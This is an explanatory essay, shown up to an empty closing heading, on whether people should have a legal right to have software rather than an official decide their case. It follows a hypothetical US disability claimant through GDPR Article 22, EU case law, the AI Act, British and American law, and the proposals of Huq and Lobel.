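# Arguments for and against a right to have a machine decide your case

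## What would a right to a machine decision be?

A right to a machine decision is a proposed legal entitlement to have software decide a person's case instead of an official or a judge. A few legal scholars have argued for versions of it. It is the reverse of the right to a human decision, which many legal systems already offer in some form and which lets people insist that a person decide their case or review a machine's decision. In this debate, a machine decision is one that software reaches without a human making or approving it. If an official receives advice from software and then decides the case, that is a human decision, however closely the official follows the advice.

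An invented case serves as the example throughout. A woman in the United States hurts her back, loses her warehouse job and applies for a disability benefit. The federal agency in charge turns her down. She can ask for a reconsideration, in which a different examiner and medical team review her claim. Most people who try this lose. If she loses too, she can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears appeals within the agency.

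This process is slow. The agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano (2026), told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that a first decision took 184 days on average in May 2026, down from 233 days two years earlier. Reconsideration takes about six months more, according to *How long will I wait for a Social Security disability hearing?*, a guide from AARP, the American association for older people. The Social Security Administration (2026) reports an average wait of 266 days for a hearing so far this fiscal year, which it calls a historic low. The total is roughly 21 months from application to hearing, not counting the time she takes to file each appeal, for which she has 60 days. Average waits at individual hearing offices ranged from 6 to 12 months in September 2025. Claimants win about half of these hearings, according to AARP. Some win on medical evidence that did not exist when they first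 applied, but others have presumably spent most of two years without money that the law owed them from the start.

Suppose a system could read her file and rule this afternoon. This is hypothetical for a disability appeal but routine for simpler claims at the same agency. The Social Security Administration says that software has processed more than 340,000 claims for Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65, from application through adjudication. The agency is now extending the method to some retirement claims.

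### Three machines that might decide her case

The oldest kind of machine runs on coded rules. A programmer writes each condition in the statute as a test, such as whether she worked long enough in jobs that paid into the scheme and whether her present earnings are under the limit. The program looks up the facts, runs the tests and returns a result. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who can read the code can find the line that caused a claim to fail. But if the programmer misread the statute, the same mistake applies to every claimant. The bigger difficulty in her case is that the claim depends on whether her back leaves her able to work, and no database records that. The agency could code this question too, for example with a table of points for how far she can walk and how much she can lift, but then whoever wrote the table has made most of the decision.

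A statistical risk score, by contrast, estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or, here, hold a job over the next year. The law professor Aziz Huq describes the usual method in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Designers gather past cases, each with a set of inputs x (for her, things like age, diagnosis and work history) and a known outcome y. An algorithm then searches for a function f(x) whose outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible, and the designers apply that function to new people. One common technique, the random forest, builds thousands of decision trees, each from a random sample of the past cases, and returns the prediction that most of the trees give. The function captures only correlation, so it can pick out claimants who resemble people who stayed out of work without identifying what kept those people out.

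A score also has to be turned into a decision. If the system gives her a 20% chance of holding a job next year, someone still has to set the cut-off below which the agency pays, and that depends on whether it is worse to refuse a person who cannot work or to pay a person who can. Someone also has to choose y, the outcome the system predicts. If designers train the system on which claimants won their hearings, it will forecast what judges do, including their mistakes. Training it on who later worked comes closer to the legal question, but people whose benefit stops when they earn have a reason not to earn, so the records don't reliably show who could work. Huq thinks welfare decisions suit such tools because the volume is high and past records are plentiful, but he rules the tools out where a decision has an ethical or other normative element. "Unable to work" doesn't clearly fall on either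 side of that line, because it is partly a prediction and partly a judgment about how much pain the law expects a person to work through.

The newest candidate is a language model, an AI system trained on text that reads submissions and writes answers. It could read the doctors' letters and the woman's own account of her day, then produce a ruling with reasons. Nobody would have to turn "unable to work" into a points table first. Ferrari (2026) describes national and local programmes in Chinese courts that already use similar software to generate draft judgments in some settings. If a judge reads the draft and adopts it, the result still counts as a human decision. The written reasons are the main attraction of a language model, but they are also a worry, because a fluent paragraph about the woman's lifting capacity may have little to do with what produced the outcome. Reasons are faithful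 if they do describe what produced it.

A real system could well combine these, with coded rules checking her contribution record and a language model reading the medical evidence.

### What "better" would mean

Most arguments for the right depend on the machine deciding better than a person would, so it helps to be clear about how decisions go wrong.

Ground truth is the correct answer, if one exists, against which a decision can be checked. There is a ground truth about whether a claimant paid into the scheme for enough years. There may in principle be one about whether she is able to work, but nobody can look it up, so researchers have to use stand-ins such as a second judge's ruling or her later employment.

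Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in cases that should come out alike. If two judges received the same file and one granted the benefit while the other refused it, that would be noise. Researchers can detect noise without knowing which judge was right, so it is much easier to study than most other kinds of error.

Bias is error that tends in one direction, either on average or against one group. Examiners who refuse too many claimants overall are biased, and so are examiners who get the overall rate right but disbelieve back pain more readily in women than in men. Detecting bias requires some knowledge of what the correct decisions were. Removing noise does not remove bias. Coded rules with a wrong threshold are consistent, but they get the same people's cases wrong every time.

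A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the claimants it gives a 30% chance of holding a job next year will hold one. A calibrated system can still be useless for telling one claimant from another. Claimants win about half their hearings, so a program that gave every claimant a 50% chance of winning would be well calibrated.

### Four rights under one name

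The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained more than a century ago that lawyers use the word "right" for several different legal relations. He argued that a right in the strict sense is a claim, which always comes with a duty on somebody else. To say that a landowner has a right that a neighbour stay off the land is to say that the neighbour has a duty to stay off it. The law professor Orly Lobel, in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), cites Hohfeld in proposing a right to an artificial decision-maker together with "a corollary duty to automate". So for each thing the woman might mean by her right to a machine decision, one can ask who would owe her a duty and what that duty would be.

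She might mean an option to have a machine make the first ruling on her claim. The agency would then have a duty to build or buy the system, keep it running, and treat its output as a real decision. Many online services carry no such duty. If the agency merely puts an automated service on its website and may take it down next month, she is free to use the service but has no claim to it. (Hohfeld called that kind of freedom a privilege.) An option at first instance would have spared her the first six months, but it would do nothing about the hearing queue she is in now unless the law extended it to appeals, perhaps by letting the machine rule first and keeping the judge available if she loses. She would seem to risk little by trying it on those terms, although a machine's refusal in the file might colour the judge's view.

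She might instead mean that the state must automate a decision once a machine makes it better than officials do. The duty falls on the agency, and in practice on the legislature that funds it. The machine then decides her case whether or not she chooses it, and also decides the case of the man behind her in the queue, who would rather see a judge, unless the law lets him decline. It is also hard to specify when the duty begins. Lobel would have the right apply when automation gives "better, safer, fairer, and more accurate outcomes", but a system might reduce noise and increase bias, or be more accurate overall and less accurate for people with rare conditions. To enforce the duty, the woman would have to prove that the machine does better, largely from records that the agency holds.

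A third possibility is a right to have any machine the state uses meet a standard of quality. Huq calls this a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", but does not mean calibration in the statistical sense. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must perform to the ordinary standards of the industry. It must also comply with due process, privacy and equality, though Huq concedes that more work is needed on what those require of an algorithm. The agency that runs the machine owes the duty, but if it uses no machine, the woman has nothing to enforce. The right therefore does not entitle anyone to a machine decision, and it could coexist with a right to a human one.

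Finally, she might mean that once the machine has ruled, no human may override it by departing from what it recommended or decided. The duty then rests on the examiners, the administrative law judge and the appeals council above the judge, who could otherwise step in. Hohfeld's more exact term for her position is an immunity, because the law would take away those officials' power to change the result. She would welcome this if the machine had awarded her the benefit, but it would block her appeal if the machine had refused her. A legislature could bar the agency from undoing an award while still letting her contest a refusal, but that rule would favour claimants and would need a different defence from the argument that machines make fewer mistakes.

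A duty to automate is different from "a prohibition on humans entering the loop", though Lobel moves from the first to the second with the words "put differently". The agency could automate every first ruling and leave the hearings as they are, so someone can accept the case for the duty and reject the prohibition.

### When there is someone on the other side

The benefit claim is an easy case in one respect. The claimant faces the state, so no private opponent stands to lose by her choice of a machine decision. If the machine wrongly decides in her favour, the cost falls on public funds.

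A tenant who sues a landlord for the return of a deposit is in a different position. If the tenant alone may choose the machine, the landlord has to accept a decision-maker that he did not pick and may have good reason to distrust. The option therefore has to become either an agreement between both parties or a rule that the court imposes on both. A bar on override also has a different effect, since it protects the winner and disadvantages the loser. The duty to automate and the quality standard are easier to apply here, because a court can owe them to both sides equally. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* suggests that it is unsettled whether American law would enforce a machine-only ruling that both parties had accepted in advance.

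Some kinds of dispute can be with either the state or a company. A motorist in England who contests a parking ticket is in dispute with the state if a council issued it, and with a company if it came from a private car park.

### Whether anyone has the right today

No known jurisdiction gives people an enforceable claim to have software decide their case. Several arrangements resemble such a right but impose no duty to provide a machine decision. In the United States, software decided some Medicare claims, but the agency chose that method, and nothing in its announcement suggests that applicants could insist on it. According to Ferrari, some Chinese programmes offer the public automated options, but these are offers rather than entitlements. European Union rules from 2006 on cross-border payment orders allow courts to automate the check on a creditor's application but don't require them to.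 Press reports said Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, but Estonia later clarified that it had no such project under way.

In England, senior judges have raised the idea in speeches, but it has gone no further. Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, suggested that AI could become the preferred way to resolve minor disputes (So, 2026, *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*). Four months later, the High Court judge Joanna Smith told a conference that there was "definitely scope" for AI to decide simple matters such as traffic and parking cases (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*). Both were talking about what courts might offer, and neither statement gives litigants a right to demand a machine decision.

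The best-known legislation on the subject, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, instead gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

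## What does the right to a human decision give people now?

The phrase "right to a human decision" covers several different protections. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three of them. A right to contest lets a person take a machine's decision to a human reviewer. A right to opt out lets her refuse the machine and have an official decide instead. The strictest version excludes machines from certain kinds of decision, whatever the person affected prefers.

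Only an outright ban on machine decisions is incompatible with letting someone choose one. The disability claimant could have a right to contest and still get a machine ruling this afternoon, then go to an official if she lost. If she had a right to opt out, she could choose not to exercise it. However, a right to contest conflicts with a rule that officials can't override the machine.

The paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision. Many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which rarely give anyone grounds to sue. There is much less enforceable law than the list suggests, and most of it is European.

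### From a French ban to a European right

France legislated first, with a 1978 data law that Huq quotes. The law barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. A second clause extended the rule to administrative decisions. The quoted rule made no exception for people who might have preferred a machine to decide.

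The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 turned the idea into an individual right. Article 15 required member states to let people refuse decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing that evaluated "certain personal aspects" of them. Each member state implemented the directive through its own legislation, so the details varied. Italy banned purely automated decisions in judicial proceedings but gave people only a right to object to those made by private bodies.

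Huq found little sign that the French law or the directive changed anything in practice. Only one German ruling seems to have touched on Article 15, and it held that the rule did not cover credit scoring. There is also little record of why the drafters wanted the rule. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave suggested that they feared automation would reduce people's role in important decisions. Huq dismisses this as a tautology because it restates the preference for human decisions without giving a reason for it. The lack of a clear reason matters because the case for a right to a machine decision depends partly on what the opposite right is supposed to protect.

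The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in May 2018. It applies directly in every member state, and organisations that break it risk fines of millions of euros.

### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Each part of that test is open to dispute.

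A European data-protection working party took "solely" in Article 22 to mean that no human is involved in the decision. The article therefore doesn't apply if an official gives the machine's output a "meaningful" review and considers other factors before deciding. Huq points out that the regulation doesn't explain how to assess the quality of that review. An agency therefore has a reason to have an employee review the output, and the claimant can't easily find out whether the employee spent an hour on her file or ten seconds.

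Refusing a disability benefit has the required effect because it settles a legal entitlement. Private decisions are harder to classify. The working party thought targeted advertising would usually fall outside the rule, but might fall within it if, for example, the advertiser knew of a person's vulnerabilities and used them.

The right also has three exceptions. An organisation may use software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Germany's law on administrative procedure, for instance, allows a fully automated official act where legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion.

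An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The wording does not require a meeting, so a written statement may be enough.

When legislation authorises the machine decision, the legislation must contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, but Article 22 doesn't require these to include human intervention. The regulation's preamble does list human intervention, but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no right by itself. State agencies would normally automate under legislation, so on the wording of Article 22 alone, a benefit claimant has a weaker guarantee of reaching a human than a bank customer has.

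A further restriction would apply to a disability claim in the EU. The woman's medical records are health data, one of the "special categories" that the regulation protects more strictly. A machine decision may use them only with her explicit consent or under legislation that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in both cases.

Article 22's provision for consent comes closest to the choice that supporters of a right to a machine decision want. It allows an organisation to offer the machine, but doesn't oblige anyone to build one. Huq also questions whether a welfare agency could rely on consent as readily as a private company, since someone who needs the money may agree to anything that gets the claim moving. Consent doesn't remove the safeguards either. An agency could offer a claimant a quick machine ruling with an official available afterwards, but it couldn't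 use her consent to make that ruling final.

### Who decides when a bank follows a score?

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the word "solely" in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score for the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If SCHUFA was right, the applicant had a problem, because the bank could say its own staff had decided, while SCHUFA, which held the details of the calculation, could say it hadn't decided anything.

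The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply even if the person never invokes it.

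This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a human decide in name only. A loan officer who always follows the score is formally the decision-maker, but the score can still count as an automated decision. The same reasoning might apply to a benefits examiner who nearly always follows a risk score from an outside supplier. It is unclear how closely someone must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. *The right to human decision* warns that human and AI decisions are already hard to tell apart in some cases, and that hybrid decision-makers will make this worse.

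In February 2025 the Court considered what such a person can find out. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. It could, for example, say how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

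Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company claiming such protection must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The right to contest a decision is of little use without a rule like this, because a person who doesn't know why she lost can't say much about what went wrong. How often human review corrects errors is a separate, empirical question.

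### The proposed rewording of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the new wording, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. This would replace the individual's right with a conditional permission for the organisation.

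That change in wording could affect how courts treat borderline cases, since they tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to change the contract exception directly, so that a machine decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

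The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were less keen on the new structure. Their first compromise text appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May 2026 again gave the person a "right not to be subject to" such decisions and set out the same safeguards for contracts and consent. But its preamble kept much of the Commission's view on contracts (Council of the EU, 2026). The fact that a human could also make the decision would not stop a company from using software alone. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

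None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and must then negotiate a final text with the member states and the Commission. In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the negotiators agree, the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

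### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves. Its heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. These include using software to help public authorities assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, and to help courts research facts and law or apply the law to a case.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. But the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so an agency could perhaps comply by having a supervisor monitor a system that decides thousands of claims. For courts, the Act's preamble goes further, stating that final decision-making must remain human, but the preamble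 guides interpretation and doesn't by itself give litigants an enforceable right.

Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about them based on a high-risk system's output, and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly set out the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even if an official made the final choice. It doesn't entitle the person to a new decision.

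The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026. The regulation took effect in July. The duties for benefits and court systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, begin on 2 August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same classification of high-risk uses, so it is doubtful how much anyone can use it before those duties begin.

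### Britain's more permissive rule

Britain kept a copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone without meeting one of the three old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so the problem of nominal reviewers remains.

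The tighter restrictions still apply to health records and other sensitive data, so they would cover a disability claim but probably not an ordinary dispute over a parking ticket. A council could let a machine reject the motorist's challenge, as long as it gave the motorist access to a person afterwards. For most everyday decisions, British law has moved from a qualified ban towards a right to contest them.

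### The United States after *Loomis*

American law has no close equivalent to Article 22. The nearest is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis challenged a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, in sentencing him. He argued that he couldn't properly examine how the tool worked and that it scored him using data about groups. His expert testified that the sentencing court didn't know whether the tool compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

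Loomis lost. The court reasoned that the tool used only public data and information he had supplied, so he could deny or explain what went into the score. He could not check how the software used the data to calculate the score. The court still held that a risk score could not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone could safely serve a sentence in the community.

Huq takes this to mean that a human judge must be in the loop. This protection is limited, because the judge may read the score, agree with it and impose the sentence it points towards, as long as other factors support that sentence too. The ruling also binds only Wisconsin's courts.

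The US Constitution may offer more. Its most promising provisions are the right to a jury in criminal trials and the right to due process, but in 2020 Huq knew of no direct challenge to algorithmic tools under either. He suspected this was because officials were still using the tools for advice and making the formal decisions themselves. If a judge can't take over the jury's role, it is hard to see how a machine could. Due process generally requires notice and "some kind of hearing". Judge Henry Friendly argued in 1975 that a hearing could sometimes take place on written materials only, so a court would have to decide whether software that reads those materials has heard the person. Europe has a similar argument about whether the guarantee of an independent and impartial tribunal in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a human judge.

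A ruling from August 2026 shows that a litigant may have little recourse against a judge who delegates a decision to AI. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a state judge in federal court in Nevada, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in his case, "without any discretionary human thought". Judges are immune from civil suits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, so he argued that a ruling she had delegated entirely was not a judicial act.

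Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case because the judge being sued was immune, regardless of how she had reached her ruling. Whether an act is judicial depends on the type of act and its setting. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before the sued judge, and nobody alleged that the events had happened outside her chambers.

The court did not find that she had used AI in this way or hold that a judge may do so. As the law professor Eugene Volokh explains in Reason, a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal in the state courts or in disciplinary proceedings. Under this ruling, though, the litigant can't sue the judge over it in federal court. An appeal would presumably need some evidence of how the judge reached the decision to succeed, and that is hard to get.

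### The courts' own rules

Some courts have tried to settle the matter through internal rules. The Quebec courts' 2026 guidelines reserve judging for judges. Canada's Federal Court had already promised not to use automated decision-making tools for its judgments without first consulting the public. Guidance for judges in England and Wales permits some uses of AI but makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name.

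The Quebec guidelines come close to the exclusion that France enacted in 1978, but courts can revise guidance more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute. The Canadian undertaking explicitly allows for a later change of position. Such rules also govern existing judges, and wouldn't prevent a legislature from setting up a separate machine tribunal for small disputes, as English judges seem to envisage in their speeches about parking cases.

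### No standard for the person who decides

Someone who succeeds under any of these rules gets access to a person, but the rules require very little about how well that person decides. Article 22 guarantees human intervention in some cases but doesn't require the human to make fewer mistakes than the software. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and its maker must declare that level. The people overseeing the system need suitable competence, training and authority, but nobody has to measure their error rate. The Act comes closest to checking human reliability in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

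Ordinary law requires judges to be impartial and often lets the losing party appeal. But an appeal deals with one ruling at a time. The disability claimant can't learn from it whether her judge refuses far more claims than the judge in the next room, and it doesn't entitle her to a more consistent one. Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision wouldn't help her either, because its standard applies only to machines. If she used a right to opt out, she would rejoin the hearing queue with no assurance that a judge would decide her claim more accurately than the software she had refused.

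## Who proposes a right to a machine decision, and do their arguments work?

Two American law professors, Huq and Lobel, have made the fullest proposals. Huq would require any machine the state uses to be a good one, while Lobel would oblige governments and companies to automate when machines do better than people. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the reasoning on this side of the debate the "Better Decision Argument". On this view, the principles people cite for a right to a human decision support only a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. This argument should appeal to the disability claimant, but it is less clear whether it gives her a right.

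### Why Huq rejects a right to a human decision

Huq points out that people take part in every machine decision, because they design and train the system. Someone who demands a human decision must therefore want a person to review her own case after the machine has dealt with it. Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to such a review.

The most obvious argument for a right to a machine decision is accuracy. The US Supreme Court has said that legal process exists to reduce the risk of error, but it has avoided recognising a personal right to a true result, even for prisoners facing execution. The Constitution requires a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all the cases it handles. A criminal trial can meet that requirement and still convict an innocent person, because proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" allows some mistakes.

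If accuracy is a property of the whole system, it supports a right to a human decision only when people are more accurate than machines overall. Huq thinks the evidence generally favors machines on tasks that both can do. In one study he cites of defendants in domestic violence cases, about 20% of those whom judges released reoffended, and the researchers estimated that machine-led decisions could halve that figure. He acknowledges that critics doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular person.

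A machine's errors might also fall more heavily on one racial group. Huq regards this as serious but treats it as a question of equality, separate from accuracy. A tool can't equalise all the common measures of false positives between groups at once, and if people decided the cases instead, they could make more errors in total, spread just as unequally.

Finally, he argues that the law should encourage the state to make better decisions over time, and that engineers can often fix a flawed tool. Unless machine errors are harder to correct than human ones, a right to a human decision may hinder that improvement. For example, in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look had a far lower hit rate.

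Huq finds the other three grounds no stronger. They are the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the worry that machines neither reason properly nor treat people as individuals, and the effects on society, such as a more powerful state. He would address those social effects directly rather than through individual claims.

He suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision only in his closing pages, and calls it a "provocative, albeit tentative, thought". He says many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed, and he wants the law to push agencies to correct them.

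### What language models change

Huq himself rules machines out where there is too little past data to learn from, or where nothing measurable captures what the decision is about. Critics of criminal risk scores say, for example, that there is no good measure of a propensity to violence. He also rules them out for moral judgments. The scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett had proposed that machines could turn broad legal standards into precise instructions for each situation. Huq replied that this assumes the law pursues a single goal, such as efficiency, which is rarely true of public law. In 2020 he found it difficult to see how machine judges could work, at least for hard cases.

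The first two limits apply to tools that learn to predict an outcome from past cases. A language model doesn't need thousands of similar claims, and nobody has to choose an outcome for it to predict. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) tells trial lawyers that generative AI can already read both sides' papers, analyse the legal issues and draft a tentative ruling quickly and competently. So a lack of data no longer stops anyone from building a machine that could rule on the woman's claim.

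But the same limits apply to showing that the machine decides cases well. To compare it with judges, the agency needs cases with reliable answers, and it has only proxies for whether a claimant is able to work.

It is less clear whether the third limit still holds. A language model will answer a moral question, such as how much pain the law should expect a person to work through, and its answer may be as thoughtful as a judge's, so Huq's view that machines can't address such questions at all is out of date. But people still disagree about what would make an answer correct, which makes it hard to establish that the machine's is better. Even if the answer is good, it remains an open question who should have the authority to give it.

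### Lobel's duty to automate

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) notes that lawmakers have produced hundreds of proposals to restrict AI but almost none to require it, even where evidence shows it is the safest option. She proposes a right to demand automation and a corresponding duty, both of which would apply when AI "outperforms human-based action".

To find out whether it does, she would compare people and machines on six axes: present performance (accuracy, consistency, safety and speed), how many people each can serve, how opaque its decisions are, how easily someone can trace its failures, how much it is likely to improve, and who is liable when it goes wrong. For disability claims, a machine would almost certainly be faster and serve more people, since running another copy costs far less than appointing another judge. How it compared in other respects would depend on the system.

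Lobel thinks part of the duty to automate could come from existing law. Courts already judge safety partly by the state of the art, so a hospital that ignored a more accurate diagnostic system might one day be negligent. A regulator could also require airlines or hospitals to automate once a system proved safer. For public agencies, Lobel appeals to constitutional values such as equal treatment, consistency and effective government.

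Lobel would sometimes go further and forbid people to intervene. In 2023 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Lobel agreed with the veto, which rested partly on evidence that an operator's override could make the roads less safe. The same reasoning would stop judges in disability cases from changing a machine's rulings once it became clear that their changes did more harm than good.

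In *Robophobia*, the law professor Andrew Woods offers an explanation for lawmakers' hesitation. He argues that people are prejudiced against machines and demand near-perfection from them while tolerating a great deal of human error. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had trusted an algorithm lost almost all faith in it after seeing it make a mistake, but reacted less severely to human mistakes. Amazon kept its human screeners and gave up on a recruitment tool that favoured men for engineering jobs, but Woods found nothing in the press coverage to show that the tool was worse than the screeners.

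One of Woods's remedies is to reverse the default, so that a court would use an algorithm for bail decisions unless someone made a compelling case against it. He would even accept machines that do worse than people now, if he were confident that they would soon do better. This may be sensible policy, because later users gain. But it can't be a right of the claimant whose case the weaker machine decides today, since she bears the extra risk for other people's benefit.

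The law professor Cary Coglianese reviewed Huq's article in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He predicted that calls for a right to a human decision may eventually give way, at least in some instances, to calls for a right to a machine decision. He pointed to eBay, which offers buyers and sellers fully automated dispute resolution. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to come back than those who never had a dispute. People who now wait years for cursory treatment by an official might welcome something similar. Such demand could persuade a legislature to offer the option, but it wouldn't show that anyone was already entitled to it.

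### From no right to a human to a right to a machine

Suppose Huq is right and the woman has no claim to a human judge. In Hohfeld's terms, the agency then has no duty to provide one. But the agency may be free to use either a human or a machine, so it doesn't follow that it has a duty to provide a machine. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't have to give a patient a private room may still give her one.

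Supporters can reply that their argument doesn't depend on the failure of the right to a human decision. According to the Better Decision Argument, people wanted human judges in order to get accurate and fair decisions. If machines are now more accurate and fair, the same reason supports having a machine decide.

Huq's account of accuracy also counts against this argument. He argues against a right to a human decision partly by saying that people are entitled only to a system with an acceptable error rate. Judges can meet that standard even if a machine would make half as many errors, so a right to the better of two adequate systems needs further justification.

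The best available argument is probably that "acceptable" doesn't have a fixed meaning. An error rate that nobody could reduce may be tolerable, but the same rate looks worse once there is a cheap way to halve it. Lobel's point about the state of the art applies here, since the law expects more care from manufacturers as safer designs become available. If courts took the same view of public decisions, an agency that kept its old system could eventually fall below the standard. The courts would still have to decide how large and how certain the improvement must be before the old system became unacceptable.

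### From the average to the individual

If judges got 200 of every 1,000 disability appeals wrong and a machine got 150 wrong, the agency would have a good reason to switch, because 50 fewer people would get the wrong result. But the machine might do this by correcting 120 of the judges' errors and making 70 new ones. The improved average would not help the 70 people who would have been better off with a judge.

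Supporters can answer that nobody knows in advance who those 70 are. When the woman has to choose, her risk of a wrong decision is 20% with a judge and 15% with the machine, so the machine is in her interest as well as the agency's. This is a good answer if she knows nothing that sets her apart from the other 999. If she has a rare spinal condition that rarely appears in the test cases, her own risk with the machine could be much higher than 15%.

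*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers three considerations for thinking about such people: how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm it could do. On this approach, the machine's good average performance wouldn't by itself justify refusing the woman her benefit if the machine had little basis for a conclusion about someone like her.

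A person may have no claim against the state to a lower risk, even when it would be in her interest. A roundabout might make a junction safer for every driver, but drivers can't normally sue the council to get one built. They can only argue that it would be a good use of public money.

The most promising legal reply comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. The Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Huq cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who read the case as valuing procedures only for the accuracy of their decisions. On that reading, an individual could argue that due process required a cheap machine that reduced errors, because it would count as a safeguard. But the Court used the test to let the agency stop a man's benefits without first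 holding a hearing, and an agency could argue that its present hearings are good enough.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* considers people who challenge grades given by an algorithm. A student might say that her own grade is wrong or that the algorithm is systematically defective. The essay favours the second kind of challenge, arguing that individual appeals can add errors as well as remove them. On this framing, the individual's claim is to "be treated by a well-calibrated instrument".

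This helps with the gap between the average and the individual, because anyone subject to a defective system can object to it without proving that her own result was wrong. But it sets a minimum standard, which both a judge and a machine might meet. Coglianese describes Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions "whether by humans or by machines". That is broader than the right Huq set out, and it would let the disability claimant challenge a hearing office where the result depended heavily on which judge she got. Remedies could include a machine, better training or a second judge.

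She has a stronger complaint about delay than about average accuracy, because she can show exactly how long she has waited. European law gives this complaint some support. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, suggest that public authorities "might even be required" to use automated systems to fulfil their duties under EU constitutional law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. Software that gathers and processes information faster could help an institution meet the time requirement.

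The suggestion about a duty is brief, however, and the discussion of delay mainly concerns the early stages, when officials collect and examine information. Galetta and Hofmann insist on meaningful human intervention in the decision itself, and they cite Italian rulings that AI should not fully replace human officials. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own assessment criteria without human review, in a judgment on airline passenger data. Galetta and Hofmann don't read the judgment as a general ban on machine learning, but it could limit which systems an authority may use.

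A duty to decide on time also leaves the authority free to choose how to meet it, and it could hire more judges. The duty would require automation only if there were no other realistic way to clear the backlog.

### Who decides that the machine is better?

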